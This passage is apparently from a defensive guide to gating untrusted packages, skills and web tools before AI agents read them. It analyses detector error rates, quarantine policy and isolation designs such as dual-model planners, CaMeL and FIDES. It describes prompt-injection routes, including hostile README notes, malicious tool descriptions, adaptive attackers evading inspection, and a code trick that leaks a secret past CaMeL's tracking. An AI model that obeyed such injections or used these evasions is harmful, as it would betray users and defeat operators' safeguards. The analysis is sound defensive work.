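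The cost weight is the sum of the multipliers that GitHub Copilot applied to one call to each model. For the second setup, it is 0.33 + 6 + 6 = 12.33. The three models used 66% more tokens than the single strong model because each read every input, but their combined weight was less than half of that model's. GitHub Next warns that the multipliers reflect its billing policy in that month. A buyer who pays by the token would have to redo the comparison.

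The strong model's three misses out of 295 and the best ensemble's four are practically the same result. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.3% to 2.9% for the strong model and 0.5% to 3.4% for the ensemble. Zero false alarms in 295 harmless inputs is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around 1%.

GitHub Next doesn't report errors separately for packages and conversations, so all four of the ensemble's misses could have been among the 95 conversations. That would make the miss rate for prompt injection 4.2%. GitHub Next also describes the second setup as the best cheap ensemble, which suggests that it compared several on these same 590 inputs and chose the one that did best. If so, that ensemble would probably do slightly worse on new inputs.

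### How far the results carry over

Half of the test inputs were harmful, but most material that reaches a real gate is harmless. Suppose one artifact in 1,000 is harmful and a gate with the third setup's error rates reviews 100,000 artifacts. It would hold about 99 of the 100 harmful artifacts and about 1,000 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the held artifacts would be harmful, compared with 99% in the test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for comparing detectors at a fixed low false positive rate, because even a modest rate can make a detector unusable when most input is harmless.

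The harmless conversations were probably easier to classify than what a gate would receive in practice. They were made by removing the injections from the harmful ones, which prevents a detector from succeeding by recognising the topic but also removes the text most likely to cause a false alarm. A real gate would have to handle security guides that quote attacks and agent skills full of legitimate instructions, and the cleaned conversations don't test for either.

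The 200 harmful packages may include many near-duplicates, and GitHub Next doesn't mention removing any. In March 2023, Datadog estimated that its dataset contained around 50 clusters of very similar packages, one with more than 500 members. If many of the 200 came from the same cluster, Canary largely solved the same problem many times. The packages were also all written for Python, while the running example and the Cline release are npm packages.

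None of the attackers in the test was trying to get past Canary. The competitors wrote their injections to fool agents, and the package authors wrote malware for developers' machines. A determined attacker could do better by building a private copy of the gate and revising an artifact until it passes, because the design is public and anyone can pay to use the models. The team that built Canary also ran and published the test, so the error rates are best read as a sign that the approach can work on known attacks.

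### An isolated agent for web tools

Canary reviews an artifact once, before the agent receives it, but an agent that uses tools on web pages keeps getting new text while it works. Lee and colleagues studied this case for WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools, such as a checkout function, to a visiting agent. The draft doesn't separate the site's own code from the advertising or analytics scripts on the same page, so a malicious script can register a tool and put instructions for the agent in the tool's description or output.

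In the WebMCP-Phalanx design, the browser labels each tool with its origin. A quarantine agent that can't call any tools then reads suspicious material at two checkpoints. The first covers a tool's description and input format, before the privileged agent sees them, and the second covers whatever the tool returns.

The team tried each kind of attack 80 times against four levels of defence and used the same language model for every agent. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker's server received the stolen data.

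| Defence | Successes through the description | Successes through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Origin labels | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| A fixed rule that strips out the text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantine agent | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Origin labels hardly helped because the malicious script was part of the page and so received a valid label. The design lets material with the best label skip the quarantine agent. A gate shouldn't allow this if an attacker can get that label for malicious material.

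Removing tool descriptions without reading them worked only when the tool's name was barely relevant to the task. As the researchers made the name more relevant, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 70%, because the agent chose the tool based on its name. With the quarantine agent, the rate stayed at 0% throughout.

In the two attacks that got past the quarantine agent, the privileged agent called a tool because of its name, before the inspection was complete. The quarantine agent gave no wrong verdict in either case. A setup script that runs before the permission check has the same ordering problem, and Lee and colleagues propose the same kind of remedy, to delay every call until the gate has checked everything the agent can see about the tool.

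Isolation did not clearly make the agent less useful. The protected agent completed 56 of 80 tasks when attacked through descriptions, compared with 61 of 80 for an agent that was not under attack, and the difference was not statistically significant. The undefended agent completed 66 even while under attack. In the checkout tasks, the malicious tool's name had led it through more of the procedure. Comparing the protected agent with the undefended agent under attack would therefore have overstated how much the defence reduced usefulness.

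These were all fixed attacks. The team also simulated an attacker who knew the quarantine agent's instructions and learned whether each attempt had worked. Nearly all of that attacker's attempts through tool descriptions succeeded. They moved the attack to a part of the tool that the agent's inspection didn't cover, rather than changing the agent's judgement, so a stronger model in the same position wouldn't have helped.

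### Independent tests of prompt-injection detectors

Neither test so far was independent. Independent evaluations mostly cover a simpler kind of detector, a small model trained to classify text as an attack or harmless. These evaluations are particularly relevant to Canary's planned pre-check, which would be this kind of detector.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, compared seven detectors, including three they had trained themselves. The best of those three reached an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out examples from the sources it was trained on. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.) But it also flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts on security and related topics from public collections. Shire and Kim could not find a threshold for any of their three detectors that gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on those prompts. Most of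 the false alarms came with high confidence.

The same detector did worse on wrapped text, flagging about 81% of the difficult harmless prompts after Shire and Kim put them inside JSON, padded them with other text or gave them an official-looking opening. If a gate packages artifacts in JSON before classifying them, its detector should therefore be tested on text in that form. A simple pattern matcher, included for reference, caught 3.5% of ordinary attacks and flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts, which fits GitHub Next's bad experience with regular expressions.

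The researchers chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't predict false alarms on everyday traffic. But a gate for packages and skills will process a lot of text about security. False alarms would be especially problematic in Canary's pre-check, because it can block an input before the three detectors can return a different result.

High scores can also depend on familiar test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 17 collections of prompts, each time leaving one out and testing on it. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. It was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same collections and 0.912 when they didn't. Part of the reason may be that detectors learn what a collection looks like, since a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy.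 This problem applies more to the trained pre-check than to Canary's detectors, which are general models that GitHub Next hasn't described training on its test data.

In another experiment, closer to Canary's detectors, Fomin asked a general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the same texts with four differently worded prompts. With one prompt, it detected 11% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 1.4%. With another, it detected 93% with a false positive rate of 18.9%, and it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The model is also much smaller than the strongest current ones, which may be less sensitive to wording. Still, changing a harm policy can alter a detector's error rates as much as changing the model can, so each version needs its own test.

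A detector's confidence is a weak safeguard. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) concerns real attacks to which a detector assigns a low probability, which the system behind it then treats as evidence of safety. The paper also argues that tests of indirect injection should place the instruction inside a document, as an attacker would, because testing a bare instruction measures something else.

Adding a language model to a conventional scanner seems to help, though not enough to match Canary's results. In *Surviving the Router* (2026), SkillSpector and a similar scanner from Cisco both missed all 24 malicious skills tested when they used only static analysis. With a language model they caught more, but the number depended heavily on which scanner was paired with which model, and the best combination still missed five. The attacks weren't designed to evade scanners.

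Nasr and colleagues tested four trained detectors against attackers that included automated search programs and human competitors. Both kinds of attacker got past each detector in many or most of their attempts, and combining detectors didn't solve the problem. Many successful injections looked like ordinary business instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text. The team still considers detectors useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, who may well account for most of the hostile material a gate receives.

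The automated attacks received the detector's score after every attempt. A gate can limit this feedback by hiding its scores and reasons from whoever submitted the artifact and by restricting resubmissions. Neither measure works against an attacker who has a private copy of the gate.

### What a fooled detector can still do

GitHub says in its documentation on agent workflows that when permissions are separated by stage, a compromised component can affect only its own stage and whatever it passes to the next one. A Canary detector passes on one of two words, so even if the README note fools it, it can't write a persuasive message to the consuming agent.

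A restricted scanner can still return the wrong word, and if two detectors make that mistake, the coordinator releases the update. The consuming agent then reads the original README with the hostile note still in it. A "harmless" verdict therefore doesn't justify giving the agent more permissions or removing the fence around the text. Keeping the hostile wording away from the agent altogether requires a different arrangement, in which the agent receives only data that another model has extracted.

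Some attackers can also benefit from a wrong "harmful" verdict. Anyone who can comment on a legitimate project's bug report could include text that looks like an injection, and the gate would hold a report the agent needed.

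## Deciding what to release, hold or reject

The gate must decide whether to release, hold or reject an artifact based on its whole manifest, which includes the detector's verdict. A poor decision rule can let through an artifact even when a scanner has detected its harmful behaviour. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six skill scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills and examined every malicious skill that got through. The scanners that used a language model produced 1,243 misses, counting a skill once for each combination of scanner and model that missed it. In 934 of these (75%), the scanner had detected the harmful behaviour but then rated it too low to block the skill or classified it as harmless or out of scope.

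### Four dispositions

The gate can release an artifact as it is, or in a reduced form such as a document without its hidden text. It can hold the artifact in quarantine until a person or a later scan settles an open question. Or it can reject the artifact permanently and keep its digest, so that it rejects the same bytes if they arrive again.

Holding and rejecting both keep the artifact away from the agent, but people can easily undo a hold. Scanners often fail to distinguish between the two. Yang and colleagues analysed 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block benign skills, and 175 of them were about content the scanner couldn't examine properly. One rule in Cisco's skill-scanner rates low coverage as a high-severity problem, which is enough to block a skill. Unread content is a good reason to hold an artifact, but it isn't evidence that the artifact is harmful.

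Public registries tend to have a further option, which is to release an artifact with a warning. According to PCQuest, ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that VirusTotal classifies as malware but leaves suspicious ones available with a warning label. The label may make a person reconsider, but an agent may install the skill anyway, so a gate in front of an agent should hold suspicious skills instead.

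### The order of the checks

A policy program can reach a disposition by going through the manifest in a fixed order.

1. Integrity: if the artifact's digest differs from the one in the manifest, or the manifest's signature is invalid, reject this copy and start again at intake.
2. Forbidden content: if the artifact contains something the policy never allows, such as known malware or an archive with duplicate file names, reject it.
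3. Coverage: if a required check is unknown or any bytes are unexamined, hold the artifact.
4. Findings: compare each finding with the powers of the consuming agent, then hold the artifact, reduce it or continue.
5. Release whatever remains.

The integrity check comes first because, if there is a mismatch, the findings may describe different bytes from the ones under review. The check for forbidden content comes before the coverage check because known malware is enough to reject an archive even if half of it is unread. The coverage check comes before the findings because a short list of findings is little evidence of safety if a scanner stopped early.

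The hypothetical package update passes the first two checks but fails the coverage check because the scan for credential access left 700 bytes of the script unread. The program should still go through the findings before it records the hold. Otherwise, someone could rerun the unfinished scan, get a clean result and release the update without learning about the README note.

The comparison with the agent's powers might look like this:

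| Finding | Agent that only summarises text | Agent with a shell and publishing credentials |
|---|---|---|
| new installation script | release | hold until someone has read the script |
| text that tries to manipulate a reviewer | release without the passage | hold |
| script sends a credential to the service that issued it | release | release if the user wants that service |
| script sends a credential to an unknown server | release with a warning to the user | hold |

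The operator's own settings must supply the list of powers, since an artifact's author could understate what the artifact will be able to reach.

Distinguishing between the last two rows would prevent many needless holds. Of the findings that led scanners to block benign skills, 36% concerned access to credentials or local settings, and nearly half of those were ordinary exchanges with a service. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent an API key back to the company that issued the key.

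### When a hold is worth its cost

The policy needs some way to decide how much suspicion justifies a hold. Let p be the probability that an artifact is harmful, given everything in its manifest. Let M be the cost of a miss (releasing a harmful artifact) and H the cost of needlessly holding a harmless one. The expected costs are

release: p × M

hold: (1 − p) × H

Holding is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

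p > H / (H + M)

Suppose a needless hold costs $50 in delay and reviewers' time, and a miss costs $50,000. The threshold is 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%. The gate should then hold an artifact that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because its 0.2% chance of being harmful is above the threshold.

M depends on what the agent can do. If the agent has no credentials or network access, a miss might cost only $500, which raises the threshold to 50 / 550, or about 9%. An artifact with a 2% chance of being harmful should go to this agent but not to the more powerful one.

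This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful artifact they look at. If they miss a fifth of them, a hold prevents only 80% of the expected damage, and the threshold becomes 50 / (50 + 40,000), or 0.12%. This small change matters much less than errors in M, which can easily be wrong by a factor of ten and make the threshold wrong by about as much. The rule is probably more useful for comparing agents than for setting a precise limit.

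Estimating p is also difficult. Tests of prompt-injection detectors showed that a scanner's confidence score is a poor estimate of p. A better estimate starts from how common harmful artifacts are and how often the scanner makes mistakes.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose 100 of 10,000 artifacts are harmful, and the gate catches 98.6% of them, the same rate as Canary's best lightweight ensemble, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about half of the flagged artifacts are harmless even though the gate classifies about 99% of all artifacts correctly.

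People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore how rare a condition is in interpreting a positive test. Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the same reasoning to software that watches computers for break-ins and concluded that such software is limited mainly by its false alarm rate.

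Canary had no false alarms on 295 harmless inputs, but its true false alarm rate could still be 1%. At that rate, each harmless input would have a 99% chance of passing, and all 295 would pass with probability 0.99²⁹⁵, or about 5%. In general, n trials without an error rule out, at the 95% level, error rates above about 3/n, which here is 3/295, or 1.02%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm.

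Reviewers can use the same arithmetic to check whether a clean result brings p below the threshold. The table assumes 1% of artifacts are harmful. skill-vetter, the scanner with the best overall balance in Yang and colleagues' tests, is a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review.

| Scanner | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Harmful among flagged | Harmful among passed |
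|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary's best cheap ensemble (at 1% false alarms) | 98.6% | 1.0% | 50% | 0.014% |
| skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 13% | 0.075% |
| SkillSpector without a language model | 52.0% | 17.3% | 2.9% | 0.58% |

With the threshold at 0.1%, a clean result from skill-vetter is just enough to release an artifact. SkillSpector's static stage doesn't meet the threshold, since about one in 170 of the artifacts it passes would be harmful. An operator who used only that stage would have to hold everything or give the agent fewer powers. The error rates come from different test sets, so the table doesn't show which tool is better.

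Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, measured the effect of rarity on real traffic. They ran a trained detector on 91,949 packages uploaded to PyPI over 37 days, of which 216 were malicious, and recalculated its results for different limits on the false alarm rate:

| Limit on false alarms | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
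| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |

When M is 1,000 times H, catching one more harmful package justifies up to 1,000 needless holds. Raising the limit from 1% to 10% catches 16 more harmful packages and adds 8,371 false alarms, or about 523 per extra catch, so it is worth doing. Raising it again to 30% isn't, because it adds 1,527 false alarms per extra catch.

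But the 10% limit also produces about 250 alarms a day that somebody has to deal with. For PyPI's administrators, Montaruli and colleagues therefore chose the 0.1% limit, which gave about two false alarms a day and missed more than half of the malicious packages. For a software company that used 584 Python packages, they chose the 10% limit. The detector wrongly flagged 46 of those packages' 1,596 releases in the same period, or 1.24 a day. Nobody attacked any of the packages during the study, so the study couldn't measure how many attacks the detector would have caught.

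Lower false alarm rates are possible. The detector in *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. The other 31 were false alarms, about 0.05% of all the packages, and 25 of those were test demos. Nobody reviewed the packages that the detector passed, so the number of malicious packages it missed is unknown.

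### Combining several scanners

When several scanners disagree, the gate needs a rule for combining their results. On the ClawHub data of Koc and colleagues, the choice of rule changes the number of holds by a factor of 76:

| Hold if | Skills held | Share of 67,453 |
|---|---|---|
| any scanner flags the skill | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| at least two scanners flag it | 6,447 | 9.6% |
| all three scanners flag it | 468 | 0.7% |

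Requiring two flags to block a skill would have released at least 172 of the 206 skills that the registry's language model classified as malicious. Of those 206, 156 had at least one flag, and they had 190 flags in total, so at most 34 could have had two or more. Requiring only one flag would still have released the 50 that had none.

Requiring agreement makes sense only if the scanners are looking for the same thing, and ClawHub's are not.

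Canary's three detectors do answer the same question, so a majority vote is reasonable there. Suppose each detector misses 5% of harmful inputs and the misses are independent. The gate fails if exactly two detectors miss the input, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

If the detectors always miss the same inputs, the gate misses 5%, and the two extra detectors add nothing. With false alarms also at 5% per detector, the possible rules compare as follows:

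| Hold if | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Either, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| any detector votes "harmful" | 0.01% | 14.3% | 5% |
| two of three do | 0.7% | 0.7% | 5% |
| all three do | 14.3% | 0.01% | 5% |

Real detectors are somewhere in between, and a small group of inputs that fools all of them is enough to remove most of the benefit. If 4% of harmful inputs fool every detector, no vote can reduce the misses below 4%. Yang and colleagues found that different scanners often raised false alarms for similar reasons, and that access to credentials was a common cause in every scanner that raised any. GitHub Next uses models from different companies to avoid shared blind spots, and lists tracking correlated failures as future work. Until someone measures how often detectors fail together, a gate's designer shouldn't rely on the 0.7% figure. The manifest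 should keep every individual vote so that testers can count these shared failures.

A gate can combine both approaches by taking a majority vote among detectors that answer the same question, then holding the artifact if the answer to any question is "harmful". False alarms still add up across questions. If four independent questions each had a 1% false-alarm rate, the gate would needlessly hold 3.9% of harmless artifacts.

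### Quarantine and its queue

PyPI has the best-documented working quarantine. When someone reported malware, its administrators' main option used to be deleting the whole project, which they could rarely undo. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), they can now hide a project from installers while they investigate. The owner can't change a quarantined project but can see its status, as can security researchers and administrators. After investigating, administrators can restore or delete the project. A restored project keeps its history and metadata (PyPI, 2024), so a mistaken report does much less harm.

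Between August and December 2024, PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects, released one and deleted the rest. The released project had contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected it after the administrators got in touch. So few projects were released because people report suspect projects and an administrator reviews each report before quarantining anything. A gate that quarantines whatever a scanner flags will have to release most of it.

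PyPI quarantines a project only after publication, when some users may already have installed it, and hides every version at once. A gate acts before the agent receives an artifact and can hold just that artifact, identified by its digest, so earlier versions stay available.

The review queue needs enough people. Suppose 500 artifacts arrive each day and the gate holds everything that any scanner flags. If scanners flag 52.8% of them, as on ClawHub, the gate holds 264 a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 88 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour days. With only two reviewers, the backlog grows by 216 artifacts every day. Holding only artifacts with two or more flags would reduce the work to about 16 hours, which two people could manage, but it would release most of the malicious skills in the data.

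The time per artifact may be much shorter. Socket, a security company, reports that PyPI's staff dealt with over 95% of malware reports in under a minute each. If 95% of the 264 artifacts took one minute each and the rest took 20, the daily work would fall to 8.6 hours. But researchers who report malware to PyPI usually link to the exact place in the file, so the staff only have to confirm it. A manifest's line numbers can help a reviewer confirm that an artifact is harmful in the same way, but confirming that one is harmless takes longer because no single line can show it.

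Public registries can have very little capacity for review. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. PyPI received 20,000 new releases a week, and administrators already spent those 20 minutes removing about 20 malicious packages. They considered a false alarm rate of 0.01% too high, although it would mean only two false alarms a week. The scanners Vu and colleagues tested flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. PyPI introduced its own malware checks in 2020 and turned them off two years later.

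These interviews are old, and PyPI has since hired a full-time security engineer and introduced quarantine. Missed malware on PyPI also usually does little harm, because many malicious packages get almost no downloads. The administrators were therefore content to miss some malware as long as the alarms were nearly always right. The operator of an agent with publishing credentials has much more to lose from a miss and reviews far fewer artifacts, so they should accept more false alarms.

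A quarantine also needs rules for what happens to artifacts while they wait:

- Investigators open held artifacts only in a disposable environment without credentials.
- Users need a way to appeal, which Vu and colleagues consider essential for any check that blocks material before release. ClawHub has an appeal process for false alarms. If the artifact's author sends a message in support of an appeal, that message is untrusted material too.
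- When a hold expires, the gate scans the artifact again or rejects it, but never releases it automatically. Otherwise, an attacker could simply wait for a busy team to run out of time.
- After a rejection, the gate deletes the contents once investigators no longer need them, since held emails and documents may contain personal data. It keeps the digest and the reason.

Attackers may also try to get harmless material held, as with the comment on a legitimate bug report. PyPI faced this problem when it planned to quarantine projects automatically. Under one proposal, two reports would trigger a quarantine if at least one came from an approved researcher, so ordinary users could not trigger one on their own, however many reports they sent. A gate that accepts outside reports could use the same rule.

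### Waiting periods for new releases

Some holds can end without a reviewer. A waiting period, usually called a cooldown, delays the use of a new package release for a few days in case someone discovers a problem with it. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), GitHub's update tool Dependabot and the package managers pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv all introduced cooldowns in 2025 and 2026 to slow the spread of malicious releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* announces a three-day default for Dependabot. The delay doesn't apply to security updates.

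The argument for waiting is that people usually discover malicious versions of popular packages quickly. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together had over two billion downloads a week. npm removed the altered versions after about two hours. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malicious Axios releases were discovered in about three hours and the packages in the s1ngularity attack were removed in four. It estimates that a 12-hour delay would have stopped both attacks from spreading. Of the ten attacks that the security engineer William Woodruff examined in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight had a window of less than a week. The altered Cline release was available for about eight hours, so a three-day delay would have prevented those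 installations too.

These figures probably make waiting look more effective than it is, because they come from lists of known attacks, and attacks that people notice quickly are the most likely to be listed. In the event-stream attack of 2018, malicious code in a popular npm package went unnoticed for nearly two months. Datadog Security Labs warns that attackers may delay the harmful part of their code until the waiting period ends, and GitHub accepts that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the sound objection that time is a weak substitute for trust, although Sonatype sells competing protection.

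Waiting also relies on other people to find the problem, as Willison (2026) points out. Problems can still be found if everyone waits, because security companies scan new releases whether or not anyone installs them. StepSecurity, for example, flagged the Cline release within 14 minutes. But a waiting period is useless for a private document or an email, since no one else will examine it, and it offers little protection against a package aimed at one company.

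A waiting period also delays fixes. Exempting security updates solves only part of this problem, because a tool can recognise a security fix only if someone has announced the flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers the Java repository Maven, found that maintainers sometimes release a fix before the flaw is public. Most projects that depend on the package are slow to adopt the fix because they update by routine. A waiting period would add a few more days, although the study suggests that most of the delay occurs before anyone proposes the update.

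A gate that uses waiting periods should count from the date each file was uploaded, not from the release date. Until recently, an attacker with a stolen token could add a new file to an old PyPI release, and a tool that checked only the release date would have accepted it immediately. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, though its maintainers know of no case of anyone exploiting the gap. When the waiting period ends, the gate should scan the artifact again with current rules and release it only if it passes.

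### A pull request as the gate

In a pull request, a software developer proposes a change on a separate branch of the codebase, automated checks run on it, and it joins the main branch only after someone approves it. Safe Agentic's *Ingestion as PR* proposes the same process for outside text that an agent will later use as reference material, such as support tickets and meeting notes.

When a new ticket arrives, a small program takes only its ID from the notification. Another program fetches the ticket from the source, writes it to a quarantine branch and opens a pull request. Fixed scripts, an outside detection service and an isolated language model then check the text. If the text passes every check, the system merges the pull request automatically. If the scripts recognise a known attack, the system closes the pull request without a review. If any check flags anything else, a person decides.

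This gives a team a record of every decision with little new software. But the proposal includes no test results, and its workload estimate is optimistic. It estimates that each reviewer will spend less than ten minutes a week, based on at most a few hundred items a day and a flag rate of around 1%. At that rate, 100 items on each of five working days would produce five flagged items a week. Reviewing them would fit the estimate at one minute each, but would take 100 minutes at 20 minutes each. With ClawHub's flag rate, reviewers would have 264 flagged items a week. Safe Agentic itself warns that tired reviewers may start approving everything, and suggests closing low-priority requests after seven days.

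The quarantine branch may also fail to keep held text from the agent. Copying a Git repository normally copies all its branches, so an agent with a copy could read the held text even if nobody had merged it. Keeping that text in a separate repository that the agent can't open would prevent this.

Safe Agentic also makes an exception to failing closed when the outside detection service is down for hours. It recommends continuing with the remaining checks and marking the affected items, because sending everything to reviewers would overwhelm them. The concern is reasonable, but held items don't have to go to a reviewer. The gate can keep them in quarantine until the service is back and then scan them automatically. The agent gets its tickets a few hours late, and a person can review anything urgent in the meantime.

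## Releasing an artifact and checking that it is still the one reviewed

Once the policy permits a release, the gate has to choose what to give the consuming agent. The choice matters most when the scanners were wrong. If they missed the README note in the hypothetical package update, the agent can still be kept from reading it by giving it only the licence and version number instead of the original package. The agent must also receive exactly what the gate reviewed, so the artifact needs another check when it is used, possibly weeks later.

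### Four forms of release

| Form | What the agent receives from the update | What the attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original bytes | the package as published | everything the agent reads and everything npm runs |
| Rebuilt copy | the package without its postinstall entry, comments and invisible characters | the visible text, and any code the agent runs later |
| Fixed schema | a form with set fields, such as licence and "removes functions: yes/no" | the values, within the permitted range |
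| Single label | one entry from a short list, such as "bug fix" | which entry |

Some uses require the original bytes. npm can't install a package from a summary, and nobody can check a publisher's signature against an altered copy. But the language model doesn't need to read the artifact for either job. The agent can call an installer with the artifact's number, so the README never enters the agent's conversation. This protects against the note in the README but not against the script, because the installed code can still do whatever its permissions allow.

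Content disarm and reconstruction software takes a file apart, keeps only the parts on an approved list, and writes a new file from them. It doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it works on new malware as well as known malware. Mild versions remove macros and keep the file type, while the harshest flatten a document into a plain PDF. *Data Import and Export*, from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, advises that converting data to another format can destroy most malicious active content. Smooks (2021), the documentation of an open-source data tool, describes a similar filter for military images entering a trusted network. The filter unpacks each file, verifies its structure and repacks it, and sets aside any that fail for a person to handle.

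Rebuilding the package update would stop npm from running setup.js, but the package might not work if the script compiles something it needs. The README note would survive because these tools remove what an ordinary program would execute, and the note is just visible text to such a program. The gate also has to sign the rebuilt copy itself, because the publisher's signature no longer matches.

With a fixed schema, ordinary code can fill in some fields, such as the version number. Other fields, such as whether the update removes a function that the user's project calls, need judgement, so a restricted model has to read the package and fill them in. As in the manifest, allowing only fixed values limits the attacker to causing false answers. Three yes-or-no fields and a licence from a list of 16 allow 2³ × 16 = 128 possible forms, so each form can carry at most 7 bits of information.

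A single loose field can undo this. For example, npm allows package names of up to 214 characters, which is enough for an instruction with hyphens between the words. Several narrow fields can also carry a message together. In the system described in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), an agent may see short values such as prices and dates on an untrusted part of the screen, unless their neighbours would become visible too, because a row of them could form free text. The code that validates the fields can also have bugs. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake* (Bratus) recommends generating it automatically from a formal model of the format, even for messages that seem simple.

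Restricting the output to a single label limits the attacker most, but a wrong label can still do damage. If the agent delays ordinary updates for three days but installs security fixes at once, an attacker can avoid the delay by getting an update labeled "security fix". Seip and colleagues argue that even one bit can be enough to steer an agent into the branch of its plan that the attacker wants. The bits also add up if the agent can keep asking questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions about the same README have over a million possible sets of answers, so the gate should limit the number of questions as well as the possible answers to each.

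### Why some content has to cross

An agent is safest when it receives nothing written by strangers. It can still do tasks that don't depend on that content, such as sorting a shop's products by name, but other tasks require some of it. In an example from Seip and colleagues, a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. The agent can't finish the task unless that name crosses the boundary. Similarly, a coding agent can't adapt a project to a package update without learning which functions changed.

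A designer can ask the user to approve each value that crosses, but tired users may approve everything, just as tired reviewers may.

### A planner that never reads the artifact

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the agent between two language models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe the pattern as follows. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads untrusted data and returns values but can't call tools. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the package update, sent to the team:

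1. The privileged model makes a plan from the user's request alone.
2. The program around the models gives the README to the quarantined model, which writes a summary.
3. The program stores the summary under the name `$summary` and tells the privileged model only that it exists.
4. The privileged model tells the mail tool to send `$summary` to the team, and the program inserts the text.

The README note could mislead the team by distorting the summary they read. But it couldn't add a recipient or start another tool, because the model that chooses the actions never reads the note. In Canary, by contrast, the agent reads the original README after a "harmless" verdict.

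The pattern doesn't help when an untrusted value determines what an action does. If the user asks the agent to write to the maintainer named in the README, the attacker chooses the address. CaMeL, a system from 2025, adds a defence against this. Its privileged model writes a program for the task, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. A policy can then block mail to an address that came from a README.

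That protection can make an agent much less useful. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

They also found gaps in its tracking. CaMeL is supposed to stop a program from emailing a secret, such as whether an account balance exceeds some limit. The program can get around this with a classic trick:

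```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > limit: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

If the balance is above the limit, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the line that changes `rich`. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when it runs an assignment to that variable under a secret condition, so `rich` still counts as public and the program sends the email. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email, so anyone watching the mailbox can tell whether the balance is above the limit.

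The other gap is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that retries a failed program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of the secret, so an attempt can leak that bit, and the loop lets an attacker repeat the process until the whole secret is out. Anyone building such a system therefore has to check the code around the tracker as well as the tracker itself.

### Labels and endorsement

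FIDES, which Microsoft offers as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, attaches two labels to each piece of content. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or user identity, which is for credentials and personal data. When content with different labels is combined, the result takes the more restrictive label of each type.

Suppose an agent reads the README, which is untrusted and public, and follows a note in it to open a file of passwords, which is trusted and private. The conversation is now untrusted and private. Even if the model doesn't detect the attack, the framework blocks the agent from posting the passwords in a public comment because the conversation is private, and can block it from overwriting a file because the conversation is untrusted.

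This is close to the low-water mark policy that Biba described in the 1970s and has the same drawback. Once the agent has read one untrusted document, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the document. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation. A developer can let users override a blocked call, but the approval request shows only the tool's name and the label that caused the block, which gives users little to base a decision on.

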